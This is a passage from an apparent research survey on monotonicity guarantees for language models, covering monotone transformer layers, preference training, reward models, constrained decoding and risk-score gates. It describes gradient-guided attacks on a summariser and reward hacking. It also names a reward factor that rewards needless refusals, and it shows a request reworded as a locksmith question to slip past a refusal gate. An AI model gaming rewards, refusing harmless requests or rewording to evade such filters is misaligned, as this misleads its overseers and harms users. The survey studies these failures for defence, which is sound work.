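For example, suppose the state has two numbers, $A$ is the single row (0.6, 0.8), and $g(s)=0.5\max(0,s-2)$. Then $A^{\dagger}$ is the same two numbers written as a column.

| State | Reading | $g$ | New state | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.1 | (1.06, 2.08) | 2.3 |
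| (3, 1) | 2.6 | 0.3 | (3.18, 1.24) | 2.9 |

The second state starts with the higher reading and keeps it. The componentwise order would not rank these two states at all.

Cooper and colleagues describe two ways to choose $A$. In one, they write pairs of prompts in which the second is stronger, such as a warning about side effects and a warning about severe ones. They train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the state, to tell the two apart, and use its weights as a row of $A$. In the other method, they take directions from existing classifiers. In both cases, $A$ stays fixed afterward.

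The proof holds for any such $A$, even one with random rows, so it can't show that the rows measure what they should. That depends on the probes, which can become inaccurate when further training changes the layers around them. If $A$ has $p$ rows, the layer responds to only $p$ readings and can move the state in only $p$ directions. If $A$ is the identity matrix, the layer can use the whole state, but the order then applies to individual internal numbers with no known meaning. Cooper and colleagues don't report which matrix they used or how many rows it had.

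It is also hard to translate statements about internal states back into statements about texts. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond Red-Teaming* with guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful content. They drew boxes around the internal states of 10,000 toxic texts and calculated the lowest score that the classifier's final layer could give inside each box. For all three classifiers they tested, the boxes contained points that the classifier would pass as harmless. But nobody can turn such a point back into a prompt, so it may not correspond to any text.

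The proof for the monotone layer has a similar gap. It compares internal states, but a text that people would call stronger is not guaranteed to produce higher readings.

### Attacks on a small summariser

Cooper and colleagues tested the design on T5-small, a Google model with about 60 million parameters that turns one text into another. Its 12 feed-forward layers hold about 40% of the parameters. They further trained two copies, one with ordinary feed-forward layers and one with monotone layers, on about 150,000 examples, mostly summaries. The models then summarised news articles from a collection left out of this training. To attack the models, Cooper and colleagues replaced words in 100 of these articles, using gradients to guide the replacements.

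ROUGE-L, the quality measure in the table, scores how closely a summary's wording matches that of a human-written one, on a scale up to 100. The first column covers 200 articles without any attack.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Successful attacks | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 26.6 | 69% | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary layers | 25.0 | 63% | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned, monotone layers | 24.2 | 19% | 0.14 |

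The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, since both models had the additional training. Monotone layers reduced the share of successful attacks from 63% to 19%. ROUGE-L fell from 25.0 to 24.2, which is less than the margin of error of about 1.4 points on each figure. On a second set of news articles, it fell from 13.3 to 12.9.

The validation loss shows a larger drop in performance. It was 2.54 with monotone layers and 2.21 with ordinary ones, which corresponds to choosing among nearly 13 equally likely next tokens instead of about 9. The new layers began close to zero, so the monotone model had lost what the original feed-forward layers had learned. This may explain part of the gap, and longer training might recover some of what was lost.

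The paper defines a successful attack in two ways. Its description of the method requires ROUGE-L to fall by more than 10%, while its results section requires the loss to rise by more than 10%. The second definition slightly favours the monotone model, whose loss starts higher, so that a 10% rise is a larger amount. The reported averages imply that an attack had to add about 0.27 to the loss to succeed against the monotone model, and about 0.22 against the fine-tuned one. This can't explain most of the difference between the models, since the average rise in loss was also less than half as large for the monotone model.

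A gap of 44 successes in 100 is also far too large to result from the choice of articles. But each model in the table comes from a single training run, so another run might give a different gap. Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with two other random seeds and got identical results, which suggests that the attack involves no randomness, in which case repeating it adds no evidence. A second type of attack, which put the same words in front of every article, raised the loss by less than 1% in all three models, so it hardly distinguishes them.

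The paper's abstract also claims relevance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. The experiments don't test any jailbreaks. An attack counted as successful if it made a summary worse, and T5-small wasn't trained to refuse requests.

### Is the weakness gone or only harder to find?

The monotone layers don't make the whole model monotone, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, and they offer no certificate of robustness. Attention and normalisation can each reverse the order between one feed-forward layer and the next. For example, suppose $A$ reads the first number of a state. The readings for (1, 0) and (2, 10) are 1 and 2, but if we divide each state by its length, they become 1 and about 0.2.

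The lower success rate must therefore have a cause other than a guarantee. Cooper and colleagues suggest weaker gradients. If $g$ uses an activation that levels off, a unit high on the curve, where it is nearly flat, passes almost no gradient back to the input. Because the weights are non-negative, raising the readings can only push the unit further along the flat part. The attack relies on gradients, so weaker ones give it less information for choosing replacements.

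But this would be true even if damaging replacements still existed. A gradient describes tiny changes around the current input, but replacing a word is a jump. A function can be flat at one point and drop steeply a short distance away, and an attack that follows the gradient would miss the drop. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe a common pattern in this field, in which a defence works against known attacks until someone finds a stronger or better-tuned one.

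The explanation also depends less on monotonicity than it seems to. If every unit in $g$ has levelled off, $g$ is constant, and the layer only adds a fixed amount to the state. Gradients then pass through as if the feed-forward layer weren't there. A model whose feed-forward layers do less might therefore resist the attack even without non-negative weights. The explanation doesn't cover ReLU, the activation in the standard T5-small, because ReLU never levels off as its input grows.

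Three experiments could show whether the monotone model is really less vulnerable:

| Experiment | If the model is less vulnerable | If the attack only searches badly |
|---|---|---|
| Apply replacements found on the fine-tuned model to the monotone one | They do much less damage | They do similar damage |
| Search by measuring the damage directly, without gradients | The gap remains | Most of the gap disappears |
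| Try every single-token replacement in some short texts | The worst case is milder | The worst case is about as bad |

The first experiment needs a control, because replacements tailored to one model usually do less damage to other models. Testing them on a second fine-tuned model with ordinary layers, from a separate training run, would show the size of that effect. Cooper and colleagues planned to test whether the fixed words from their second attack also work on other models, but report no results.

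The last experiment would be the most conclusive, because it doesn't depend on the quality of a search. T5's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so a text of 100 tokens has about 3.2 million single replacements, which is manageable for such a small model.

None of these experiments would show that monotonicity caused the resistance to the attack. Testing that would require training a copy with the same $A$ and the same size of $g$, but with weights of either sign. If this copy resisted the attack equally well, the cause would be the narrow form of the update or the reinitialization of the feed-forward layers.

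### Guarantees on larger models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication or a version for a larger model. Other researchers have built different guarantees into transformers, including much larger ones.

*Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) adds a monotone output stage to language models with up to 72 billion parameters. In the paper's main task, the model chooses among eight ordered expressions of quantity, from "none" to "all". A small network first converts the model's internal state into a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of students who passed a test. The output stage then picks the expression whose learned centre is closest to that number. If three neighbouring centres were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the choice would change at the midpoints, 0.35 and 0.65. Raising the number can therefore never lead to a lower expression.

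The guarantee applies only after the model has produced the number. On 200 pairs of sentences, the monotone stage put 96.4% in the right order, compared with 90.9% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. The remaining errors come from misjudging the share a sentence describes. On 40 sentences that express a share in words, such as "vast majority", the monotone stage was right 15.8% of the time, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing. When Zhang and Alanwar supplied the correct share as a number, it was right 73.3% of the time.

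The monotone stage may also reduce accuracy. In one comparison on a model with 7 billion parameters, the monotone stage alone classified 46.2% of test examples correctly and ordinary fine-tuning 51.3%, though results varied by more than two points between runs. The solar forecasts made with lattices also combined an unconstrained network with a monotone part, but their constrained input bypassed the unconstrained network. Here the unconstrained network produces the constrained input, so the guarantee covers much less.

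A Lipschitz bound on the whole model would provide a certified limit on how far a small change in the internal representation of a text can move the output, which Cooper and colleagues' design lacks. It would not make the model monotone, because the term that Nolte and colleagues add to a bounded network increases linearly with a numerical input, and text doesn't supply one.

Even a Lipschitz bound alone reduces accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced such a bound on transformers throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter model, with a bound below 10, predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to constrain the model in practice.

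Attention is again part of the difficulty because, as Brau and colleagues note, it is the one standard layer without a Lipschitz bound. Its weights depend on products of the inputs, so its slope can grow without limit as the inputs get larger. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) replace it with a version that has a built-in bound. They prove that the resulting transformers can approximate functions that obey such a bound, however many tokens the text has. The theorem doesn't determine how large the bound has to be for accurate language prediction.

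## Does training on a preference move a model towards what was preferred?

The previous sections used monotonicity to describe how a model's output responds to its input, but it can also describe how a model responds to its training data. AI companies train language models on judgements that one answer is better than another. This training can make both answers less likely, even though one would expect each judgement to make the better answer more likely. Under fairly general conditions, training still widens the gap between them, but that is a weaker guarantee than most people who compare answers would assume.

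### From a comparison to a loss

Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a prompt and decides that $y$ is better than $z$. The model gives the answers scores $s_y$ and $s_z$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, the probability of this choice is the sigmoid of the gap:

$$P(y\text{ beats }z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_y-s_z)}}.$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice, so it falls as the chosen option's score rises relative to the other's.

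In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use this loss to train a reward model. They then train the language model to write answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and uses the score

$$s_y=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the language model writes $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give the derivation. In the exact solution of the second stage of RLHF, the reward equals this score plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt, and that term cancels in the gap.

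The loss therefore controls how the two probabilities compare, but not how large they are. Suppose both answers start at 10%. If training reduces $y$ to 5% and $z$ to 1%, the gap has grown, but the 14 percentage points they lost have gone to answers that nobody compared.

### Falling scores in Llama models

Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, looked for this effect in six Llama models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of compared answers, and recorded how each training step changed the scores of the better and the worse answer. Either score could rise or fall, so a step on "$y$ is better than $z$" sometimes lowered the score of $y$. Models without prior instruction training tended to behave more as expected, but the researchers call this pattern far from robust.

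Preferred responses can also keep becoming less likely as training continues. Pipano and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, using four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the other three. The model's summaries also got worse with further training. GPT-4 preferred them to the original model's in 51.8% of cases after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. This doesn't prove that the falling probabilities made the summaries worse, since overtraining could cause both.

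Pipano and colleagues also tested a modified loss, SquaredPO, which regularises an answer more strongly as its probability falls. With this loss, only 4.21% of the early falls continued through every pass. Preferred summaries still became less likely on average, though by less. The win rate after four passes was 51.0%, barely better than no training at all, so the new loss mainly prevented harm.

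### The gap still widens

Bareilles and colleagues proved that a weaker form of monotonicity survives. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss. We add the comparison "$y$ is better than $z$" with a small weight $\varepsilon$ and let the parameters settle at the new minimum nearby. If $g$ is the gradient of the gap $s_y-s_z$ with respect to the parameters, the gap changes by approximately

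$$\varepsilon\,\alpha\;g^{\top}H^{-1}g.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which the new comparison's loss falls as the gap grows, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. The new comparison pushes the parameters along $g$, and $H^{-1}$ bends that push to account for the rest of the data. It never bends it by 90 degrees or more, so the gap grows. The theorem requires that:

- the added weight is small enough;
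- the starting point is a strict minimum, where the gradient is zero and the loss curves upwards in every direction ($H$ is positive definite);
- the loss is twice differentiable and always falls as the gap grows;
- the scores change smoothly with the parameters, and $g$ is not zero.

The Bradley–Terry loss meets the third condition, so the theorem covers DPO. SLiC's loss, $\max(0,1-\text{gap})$, fails it because it has a kink at 1. IPO's loss, $(1-\text{gap})^2$, fails it because it pulls the gap towards 1 from either side, so if the gap is already 1.5, another vote for $y$ tends to narrow it. The theorem also doesn't cover DPO-Positive, Cal-DPO and SimPO, because their losses depend on more than the difference between the two scores.

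Assuming a small weight is realistic, because one comparison is usually a tiny part of a large data set. Assuming a strict minimum is harder to justify, because a network with billions of parameters usually has directions in which the loss is flat. If the model can rank every training pair correctly, the Bradley–Terry loss may keep falling as the gaps grow, and without regularisation there may be no minimum to reach. Engineers also tend to stop training early.

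A single small gradient step on one comparison widens the gap in proportion to the squared length of $g$, even if the model is not at a minimum. But a real training step combines many comparisons, and the others can shrink this gap. If the loss is convex in the parameters and the regularisation is strongly convex, as with linear scores and a squared penalty, the result holds for any number of added comparisons, not just for a small weight.

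### A vote that lowers both scores

Training on a preference can lower the preferred item's score even in a simple model. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features, with $y=(1,0)$ and $z=(2,1)$. The gradient of the gap between the scores of $y$ and $z$ is $y-z=(-1,-1)$, so a step on "$y$ is better than $z$" lowers both weights by the same amount, $\eta$. The score of $y$ falls by $\eta$ and the score of $z$ falls by $3\eta$, so the gap grows by $2\eta$.

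The table shows a step that lowers the weights from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.3, −0.1). The table also includes a third answer, $w$, that the annotator never saw.

| Answer | Features | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $z$ | (2, 1) | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| $w$ | (1, −1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Before the vote, $y$ scored higher than $w$. Afterwards it scores lower, although the only new information was in its favour.

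An answer's probability can rise even when its score falls. If the model chose among these three answers with probabilities proportional to $e^{s}$, the probability of $y$ would rise from 27% to 30%, because $z$'s score falls so much. With ten answers like $w$ instead of one, the probability of $y$ would fall from 8.4% to 7.5%. A language model has far more alternatives than ten. With the DPO score above, which compares an answer's probability with a fixed starting value, a lower score always means a lower probability.

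In general, one small step changes the score of $y$ in proportion to

$$\|\nabla s_y\|^2-\nabla s_y\cdot\nabla s_z,$$

which is $1-2=-1$ in the example. The first term is the direct effect of pushing $y$ up, and the second is the side effect of pushing $z$ down. The side effect is large when both answers depend on the same parameters, as two answers to one prompt often do. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise links the problem to pairs of similar answers.

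### What an annotator's vote is worth

An annotator who prefers $y$ to $z$ reports only that $y$ is better than $z$, and the theorem about the gap matches that report. The weaker guarantee is reasonable in that sense, because if both answers are poor, making both less likely may be the right response.

This is a problem for people who expect voting for an answer to help it. In the example, someone who wants $y$ to beat $w$ would do better to vote against $y$, because a step of the same size would then raise the score of $y$ from 0.5 to 0.7 and leave $w$ at 0.4. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* that people who notice such effects may want to withdraw truthful comparisons or vote tactically. This matters most when people have a stake in the result, for instance when they rate videos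 for a public recommendation system.

### When the preferred answer is sure to gain

One remedy is to change how strongly a training step pushes each answer. DPO gives the two pushes equal weight. Let $r$ be the weight on raising $y$ divided by the weight on lowering $z$, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that when $\rho$ is positive, $y$ does not fall and $z$ does not rise if

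$$\rho\,\frac{\|\nabla s_z\|}{\|\nabla s_y\|}\;\le\;r\;\le\;\frac1\rho\,\frac{\|\nabla s_z\|}{\|\nabla s_y\|}.$$

In the example, $r$ has to be between 2 and 2.5. At 2.2, the weights move in the direction $2.2\,(1,0)-(2,1)=(0.2,-1)$, so $y$ gains 0.2 and $z$ loses 0.6. But $w$ gains 1.2, so $y$ still falls relative to $w$, which was not in the comparison. The condition applies only to the two answers compared, and only for a small step.

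Chen and colleagues built a method that keeps adjusting $r$ towards the middle of this range. With DPO on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it raised the average over six benchmarks from 44.8% to 45.3%. On a Mistral model of the same size, it raised the average from 24.3% to 36.4%, but the unadjusted model had scored only 22.7% on ARC, about what guessing would score on a test that mostly has four options per question. The method seems to have rescued a failed run there, which is useful but is little evidence of its value when training goes well.

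The stronger property does hold if every answer has its own separate score and a squared penalty keeps the scores near zero. Bareilles and colleagues proved that a vote for $y$ then never reduces $y$'s lead over any other answer, so the probability of $y$ can't fall. However, such a model gives a score of zero to any answer that nobody has compared, so it can't judge new text.

Fageot and colleagues found models that can generalise and still guarantee that a vote for an item never lowers its score. For example, a video's score can be the sum of a score for its channel and a correction for that video. More generally, let $X$ be the matrix of inner products between the items' feature vectors. The guarantee holds if, for every $\lambda>0$, the inverse of $X+\lambda I$ has no positive entries off the diagonal and each of its rows has a positive sum. The pair $y$ and $z$ fails this test because,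 when $\lambda$ is close to zero, the second row of the inverse is close to (−2, 1), which sums to −1.

In simulations with random features, the guarantee usually held when there were many features per item and rarely when items far outnumbered features. For a language model, the items are all possible answers, and their number grows exponentially with answer length. Bareilles and colleagues give a related condition for general models, which is that no answer influences the score of $y$ more than $y$ itself does. They think a language model is highly unlikely to meet it.

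Developers can still reduce the problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites evidence that removing pairs with very similar internal representations can work better than adding a term that rewards the model for imitating good answers. *ECHO* (2026) found that a term that keeps the preferred answer likely delayed but did not stop a related drift in the model's internal states.

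### Reward models with non-negative weights

A reward model can also be monotone in the sense of the earlier sections. Suppose it rates an answer on several named qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,q_k(x,y),\qquad w_k\ge0.$$

If one quality score rises and none falls, the reward can't fall. A lattice or a monotone network could replace the sum and let the qualities interact. The same guarantee would apply to any monotone decision rule placed after a model.

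This structure does not guarantee that a vote for an output raises its score. In the worked example, the features of $y$ and $z$ and the starting weights are all non-negative, yet a vote for $y$ lowered its score. The score would still fall if the second weight were reset from −0.1 to zero after the step.

The guarantee also covers only how the quality scores are combined into a reward. If an invented citation raises an answer's accuracy score, a sum with non-negative weights passes that error on to the reward. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) notes that labels for separate qualities are expensive and that the individual scores remain opaque. Inspecting the weights may not help much either. *reward-lens* (2026) reports that, in two production reward models, a component's linear contribution to the reward did not predict its causal importance.

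Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, let the reward model learn the qualities itself. A language model reads the answer and computes 1,024 non-negative factors, and the reward is their weighted sum, with weights that are also non-negative. Training favours factors and weights close to zero, so most of them have little effect. As Duan and colleagues acknowledge, the language model that computes the factors can respond to the text in non-monotone ways. The sign restriction therefore excludes little, because a model that can't subtract points for rudeness can still learn a factor that adds points for politeness.

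The aim was to reduce reward hacking, in which training produces answers that earn a high reward without being good. Reward models often give longer answers too much reward. On test pairs where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for the new one. But the ordinary model chose the better answer in only about a third of these pairs, and the new model improved on this by 2.7 percentage points, so it still preferred the worse answer most of the time.

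In another test, reward models picked the best of up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a larger "gold" reward model scored the selected answers. With answers from Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary model gave its selections the highest rewards, but they got the lowest gold scores, while the non-negative model's selections got the highest gold scores. This is good evidence of less exploitation, though the gold model was trained on the same collection of preferences and may share some of the same biases.

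The results from full RLHF are weaker than reported. Duan and colleagues give average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 percentage points on eight benchmarks for two Llama models, but their averages for the starting models don't match the individual scores in the same table. Recalculating them gives a rise from 67.5% to 75.0% for the first model, nearly all of it from two benchmarks, and from 62.1% to 62.3% for the second. Two human experts preferred the first model's answers after training in 51% of comparisons and its answers before training in 31%. But comparing the model with itself before training doesn't show that non-negative weights were better than ordinary ones.

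These experiments also introduced non-negativity, sparsity and a treatment of uncertainty together, so the gains can't be credited to non-negativity alone. Non-negativity could even make exploitation easier. The property that protects monotone malware detectors from padding helps the writer in a reward model, because extra content that raises one factor without lowering another can never reduce the reward. The defence has to come from factors that are hard to inflate.

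After training, Duan and colleagues used GPT-5 to name the most heavily weighted of the learned factors, and it described Factor 343 as "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply". The factor responded most strongly to an answer that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model requires every weight to be positive, and this factor's weight is 0.0302, so a needless refusal of this kind raises the reward, all else equal.

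## Which behavioural rules could be guaranteed for a general-purpose model?

Engineers can guarantee the format of a model's output. They can also guarantee how a decision responds to a risk score, once another program has computed that score. They can't yet guarantee a rule about what a text means.

The proofs for monotone credit models relied on an input with a meaningful order, a property defined on that input, and layers that preserve the property. Text has no such order, and attention layers wouldn't preserve one even if it did, including those in Cooper and colleagues' partly monotone transformer.

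Four kinds of rule meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Rule | What the rule is defined on | Guarantee available now |
|---|---|---|
| The output has a certain format | Strings that a program can check | Every completed output is valid |
| A higher risk score never loosens a restriction | Numbers computed from the text | Holds for the scores, not for the text |
| A small change has a limited effect | Distances between internal vectors | Holds, but the limit is huge or the model is much less accurate |
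| Greater stated danger never brings a more permissive answer | Meaning | None, only tests |

### Masking invalid tokens

A format rule needs a definition of valid output that a program can check while the model is still writing, but it doesn't need an ordered input. The usual example is JSON, a text format for passing data between programs, in which a missing bracket can make the whole output unreadable.

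A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. In constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens could continue a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

$$p_C(s_t\mid s_{<t})=\frac{p(s_t\mid s_{<t})\cdot\mathbf 1[s_t\text{ is allowed}]}{Z_t}.$$

Here $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $Z_t$ is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose the answer must be "yes" or "no", and the model gives 50% to "Sure", 30% to "yes" and 20% to "no". Then $Z_t=0.5$, and the mask raises "yes" to 60% and "no" to 40%.

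The output's format is valid by construction, because the mask works the same way whatever the model's weights are. The guarantee assumes that the program implements the format correctly and that at least one allowed token has positive probability at every step. It covers only completed outputs, since a length limit can cut off an output partway.

The method extends to diffusion language models, which fill in tokens in a flexible order instead of from left to right. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports a test in which such a model wrote calls to software functions in JSON. Accuracy was 63.9% when the model always chose its most likely option and 22.3% when it sampled at random, largely because random sampling produced far more invalid outputs. With the constraint, random sampling was almost as accurate as always choosing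 the most likely option.

### Does the mask make answers worse?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that a mask can't reduce the chance of a correct answer, provided that the correct answer is valid and that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. If we multiply the formula over all $T$ tokens, the probability of a valid answer $Y$ becomes

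$$P_C(Y)=\frac{P(Y)}{Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_T}.$$

No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so this is at least $P(Y)$.

The theorem allows the mask to favour a wrong answer much more than the right one. Suppose a form accepts only "New Zealand" or "Australia", and "Australia" is correct. The model starts with "New" 90% of the time and then writes "Guinea" in 99% of those cases.

| Answer | Without the mask | With the mask |
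|---|---|---|
| New Guinea (invalid) | 89.1% | 0% |
| New Zealand | 0.9% | 90% |
| Australia | 10% | 10% |

The mask allows "New", because it could lead to a valid answer, and then forces "Zealand". Accuracy stays at 10%, as the theorem guarantees, but most of the errors have changed from invalid answers that software would reject to valid ones that it would accept. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies this as the main worry with small models.

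Among the valid answers, the model itself preferred Australia by 10 to 0.9, so sampling in those proportions would make it correct 92% of the time. But *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that exact sampling of this kind is intractable in general, so existing methods only approximate it.

Lee and colleagues measured how output formats affect accuracy on questions in mathematics, science and logic. For six open-weight models, asking for a format such as JSON or LaTeX reduced accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points compared with free text. Enforcing the format with a mask reduced it by another 1.6 points. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and often improved. However, one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59.4 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML, although it gained 2.2 points with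 JSON.

These losses don't contradict the theorem. In Lee and colleagues' single-pass tests, the model had to reason inside the required format, so the mask could change the reasoning as well as the answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is unpredictable when the mask can change the reasoning. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", results on competition mathematics generally improved, but one model got 6.6% worse.

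The remedy is to let the model reason freely and mask only the final answer. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating the reasoning from the answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does this in a single pass, with valid output every time and only 5 to 20 extra tokens. Masking the whole output can also be slow. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long to solve maths word problems with constrained decoding as without it.

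A mask can also add information. Nguyen and colleagues asked six Qwen models to join the last letters of four names. The models reasoned freely, and a second step extracted the answer. When a mask required exactly four letters in that step, accuracy rose by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points for plain-text answers. The reasoning was the same with and without the mask, so the gain came from the mask. But for most questions, much less is known about the answer in advance.

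Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, many of them from 2025 or earlier. Newer closed models lost little answer quality, so the loss is probably a minor concern for the strongest current models.

Format rules can also restrict what a model does. An email assistant whose permitted commands include "draft" and "archive" but not "delete" can't issue a delete command, whatever instructions it finds in a message. It can still archive the wrong message or draft a harmful one. Similarly, a mask can ban a list of words, but the model can express the same idea in other words.

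### A monotone gate over risk scores

Many developers screen requests with classifiers that score each request's risk. These scores are numbers, so a monotone model can turn them into a decision that never becomes less restrictive when a score rises.

Suppose one classifier scores how dangerous the requested information is, and another scores how strongly the wording suggests a harmful purpose. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the gate computes

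$$r=0.6\cdot\text{danger}+0.4\cdot\text{intent}.$$

The gate refuses a request if $r$, the weighted sum of its two scores, is at least 0.6. It allows only general information if $r$ is from 0.3 up to 0.6, and a full answer if $r$ is below 0.3. Neither weight is negative, so the gate is monotone in both scores. A single check with both scores at 0.6, where $r=0.36+0.24=0.6$, proves that the gate refuses every request with both scores at 0.6 or above.

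Now suppose a burglar asks for help in two ways:

| Request | Danger | Intent | $r$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I get into my neighbour's house while they're away? | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | Refuse |
| I'm training as a locksmith. How do I open this type of lock without its key? | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.28 | Answer in full |

The second request gets the burglar the same information. Because both scores fell, the gate could loosen the restriction without breaking the rule, and it did so even though this was not the intended behaviour.

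Improving the gate can't solve this, because the errors are in the scores it receives. As with a reward model that adds up quality scores, the guarantee covers only what happens after an unconstrained network has read the text. Better classifiers would help, but a real apprentice might send exactly the same words as the burglar, and no classifier that sees only those words could tell them apart.

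Monotone malware detectors withstand padding because their designers chose features that attackers can't easily switch off, whereas rewording a request takes almost no effort. A developer could make rewording less effective by replacing each score with its highest value so far in the conversation, as the credit model with running numbers did for a borrower's worst exposure. After the first request, the scores would stay at or above 0.7 and 0.9, so the gate would refuse the locksmith version too. But the burglar could open a new conversation or ask the second question first. And someone whose innocent question set off a false alarm would face refusals for the rest of the conversation.

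### How Newhouse and colleagues bounded a transformer

A Lipschitz bound requires a distance between inputs rather than an order, and we can measure distances between the vectors that represent tokens in a transformer.

To get a bound for the transformer, Newhouse and colleagues had to remove layer normalisation and replace standard attention with a version that scales its weights differently and has a bound as long as its inputs are limited in size. They also capped how much each weight matrix could stretch its input after every training step.

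The connections that add each block's result to its input also needed to change. If a block has a bound of 1, then $x+\text{block}(x)$ has a bound of 2, and 24 such blocks in a row would have a bound of $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. With $N$ blocks, Newhouse and colleagues use the weighted average

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\text{block}(x),$$

which keeps the bound at 1 if every block has a bound of 1. But if each of 24 blocks has a bound of 100, each average multiplies the total by $(23+100)/24\approx5.1$, and the result is about $10^{17}$.

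The models that predicted text well needed looser caps, where the cap is the most that a weight matrix can stretch its input. The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters. An activation is a number inside the network.

| Cap | Lipschitz bound | Correct next tokens | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |
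| None (ordinary model) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a cap of 16 also trained on four times as much text as the ordinary model.

These bounds are probably far too pessimistic, because the calculation combines the worst case for every layer, and those worst cases may never occur together. The small activations suggest that the network operates far from them. Tighter methods exist, but computing the exact limit is hard, and a guarantee requires a limit that can be proven.

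Even the bound of 10 allows large changes in behaviour, such as a refusal becoming an answer. If an edit moves the input by a distance of 1, the score behind a token's probability can rise by 10, which multiplies the token's odds against another token by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Distance also means less for text than for images. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same accuracy of about 45% and bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The one with the lower bound stayed more accurate when they altered the images to cause mistakes. That is an improvement, because a slight change to the pixels shouldn't change what an image shows. In a text, adding the word "not" should often change the answer completely, while a full rewrite may keep the same meaning. A useful bound would need a distance that puts paraphrases close together and contradictions far apart, and the distance between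 lists of numbers in a transformer doesn't guarantee either.

### Rules about meaning

Cooper and colleagues suggest that describing a situation as more severe or risky should not make a model's response more permissive. This resembles the rules for credit scores, but someone has to judge which description is more dangerous and which answer is more permissive, because neither comparison has a definition that a program could apply to every text.

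The rule also has exceptions. Someone who asks how to open a locked car without the key might reasonably get a cautious answer. If they add that a baby is inside on a hot day, the danger is greater, and the answer should be more permissive. A precise rule would have to distinguish danger that the answer could cause from danger that it could prevent.

For now, researchers can only test such rules on examples. A directional test changes a prompt, for instance by stating a greater danger, and checks whether the answer moves in the direction it should. A consistency test checks that answers are consistent with each other, for instance that a paraphrase gets the same decision. These tests can find violations but can't prove that there are none.

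As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published how often models violate the rule about danger. Cooper and colleagues write that current models frequently violate expectations of this kind, but give no figures. The closest measurements come from Cho and Koshiyama's OptimismBench, where probability estimates moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. A model might do better or worse on danger, which developers train it to notice.

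Measurements of such a rate have to allow for randomness in the answers. Suppose a model refuses a mild request 30% of the time and a more dangerous version 50% of the time, so its refusal rate moves in the right direction. If a tester collects one answer to each, there is a $0.3\times0.5=15\%$ chance that the model refuses the mild request and answers the dangerous one, which the test would record as a violation. With 100 answers to each, the 20-point gap would be about three times its standard error, so the tester could see the true direction.

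### Training until the test passes

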